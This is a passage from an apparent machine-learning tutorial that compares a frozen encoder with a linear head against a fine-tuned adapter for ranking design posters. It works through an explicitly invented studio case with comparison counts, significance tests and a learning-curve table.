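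Changing the encoder means embedding every poster again and refitting every head, because coordinates from two encoders aren't comparable. This requires the original posters and comparisons, so both are worth keeping. As a rough guide to the computing time, Sun, Shen and Ton took about 16 GPU-hours to embed 1.4 million chatbot answers. A frozen encoder changes only when its owner replaces it, provided the owner keeps a copy of the weights, but an encoder behind a commercial service may change without warning.

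### An invented case, from 400 comparisons to a decision

A studio wants to rank new posters for a client whose eight reviewers share one brand style. It has 100 briefs with eight posters each, and it pairs the posters within each brief so that every poster appears once. This gives 400 comparisons, 50 per reviewer. The same reviewers will judge future posters, but those posters will answer new briefs, so the studio splits the comparisons by brief into ten groups.

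Reviewers often mention letter spacing. A linear probe on the frozen embedding detects it in edited posters 84% of the time, so the embedding contains at least some of what they care about. The studio then tunes two models, a linear head on the frozen encoder and a rank-8 adapter, trying 20 settings for each. When trained on answers chosen by coin flip, the head reproduces 74% of its training comparisons and the adapter reproduces 97%.

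On held-out briefs, the frozen model predicts 252 of the 400 comparisons correctly (63%) and the trained model 244 (61%). They disagree on 80, and the frozen model is right on 44 of those. A sign test on these 80 gives a p of about 0.43. Resampling whole briefs gives a 95% range for the difference in accuracy from 3 points in favour of the trained model to 7 points in favour of the frozen one. The studio can't tell which model is better, but training the encoder is unlikely to add more than about 3 points at this size.

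| Training comparisons | Frozen | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 58% | 54% |
| 180 | 61% | 58% |
| 360 | 63% | 61% |

The gap shrinks by a point each time the number of comparisons doubles. If that continued, the curves would meet at about 1,440 comparisons. But each figure has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so this estimate is little better than a guess.

Next, the studio scores 1,000 new posters with both models and pays for 200 more comparisons. The frozen model's picks beat the trained model's picks in 54 of 100 comparisons (p ≈ 0.48). Against random posters, the frozen model's picks win 42 of 50 comparisons and the trained model's picks win 40 of 50. Both models are useful, and neither is clearly better at choosing. The studio has 29 other clients, so it keeps the frozen encoder, stores the embeddings and fits a head for each client.

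Several results would have changed this decision. If the probe had not detected letter spacing in any layer, the studio would have tried another encoder and then training. If the trained model's picks had won 61 or more of the 100 direct comparisons, the studio would have used that model for this client despite the cost. If it had no other clients, it might have accepted a smaller advantage. The studio plans to repeat the test when it has 1,500 comparisons, and to switch if the trained model is then at least 3 points ahead and the 95% range excludes zero.
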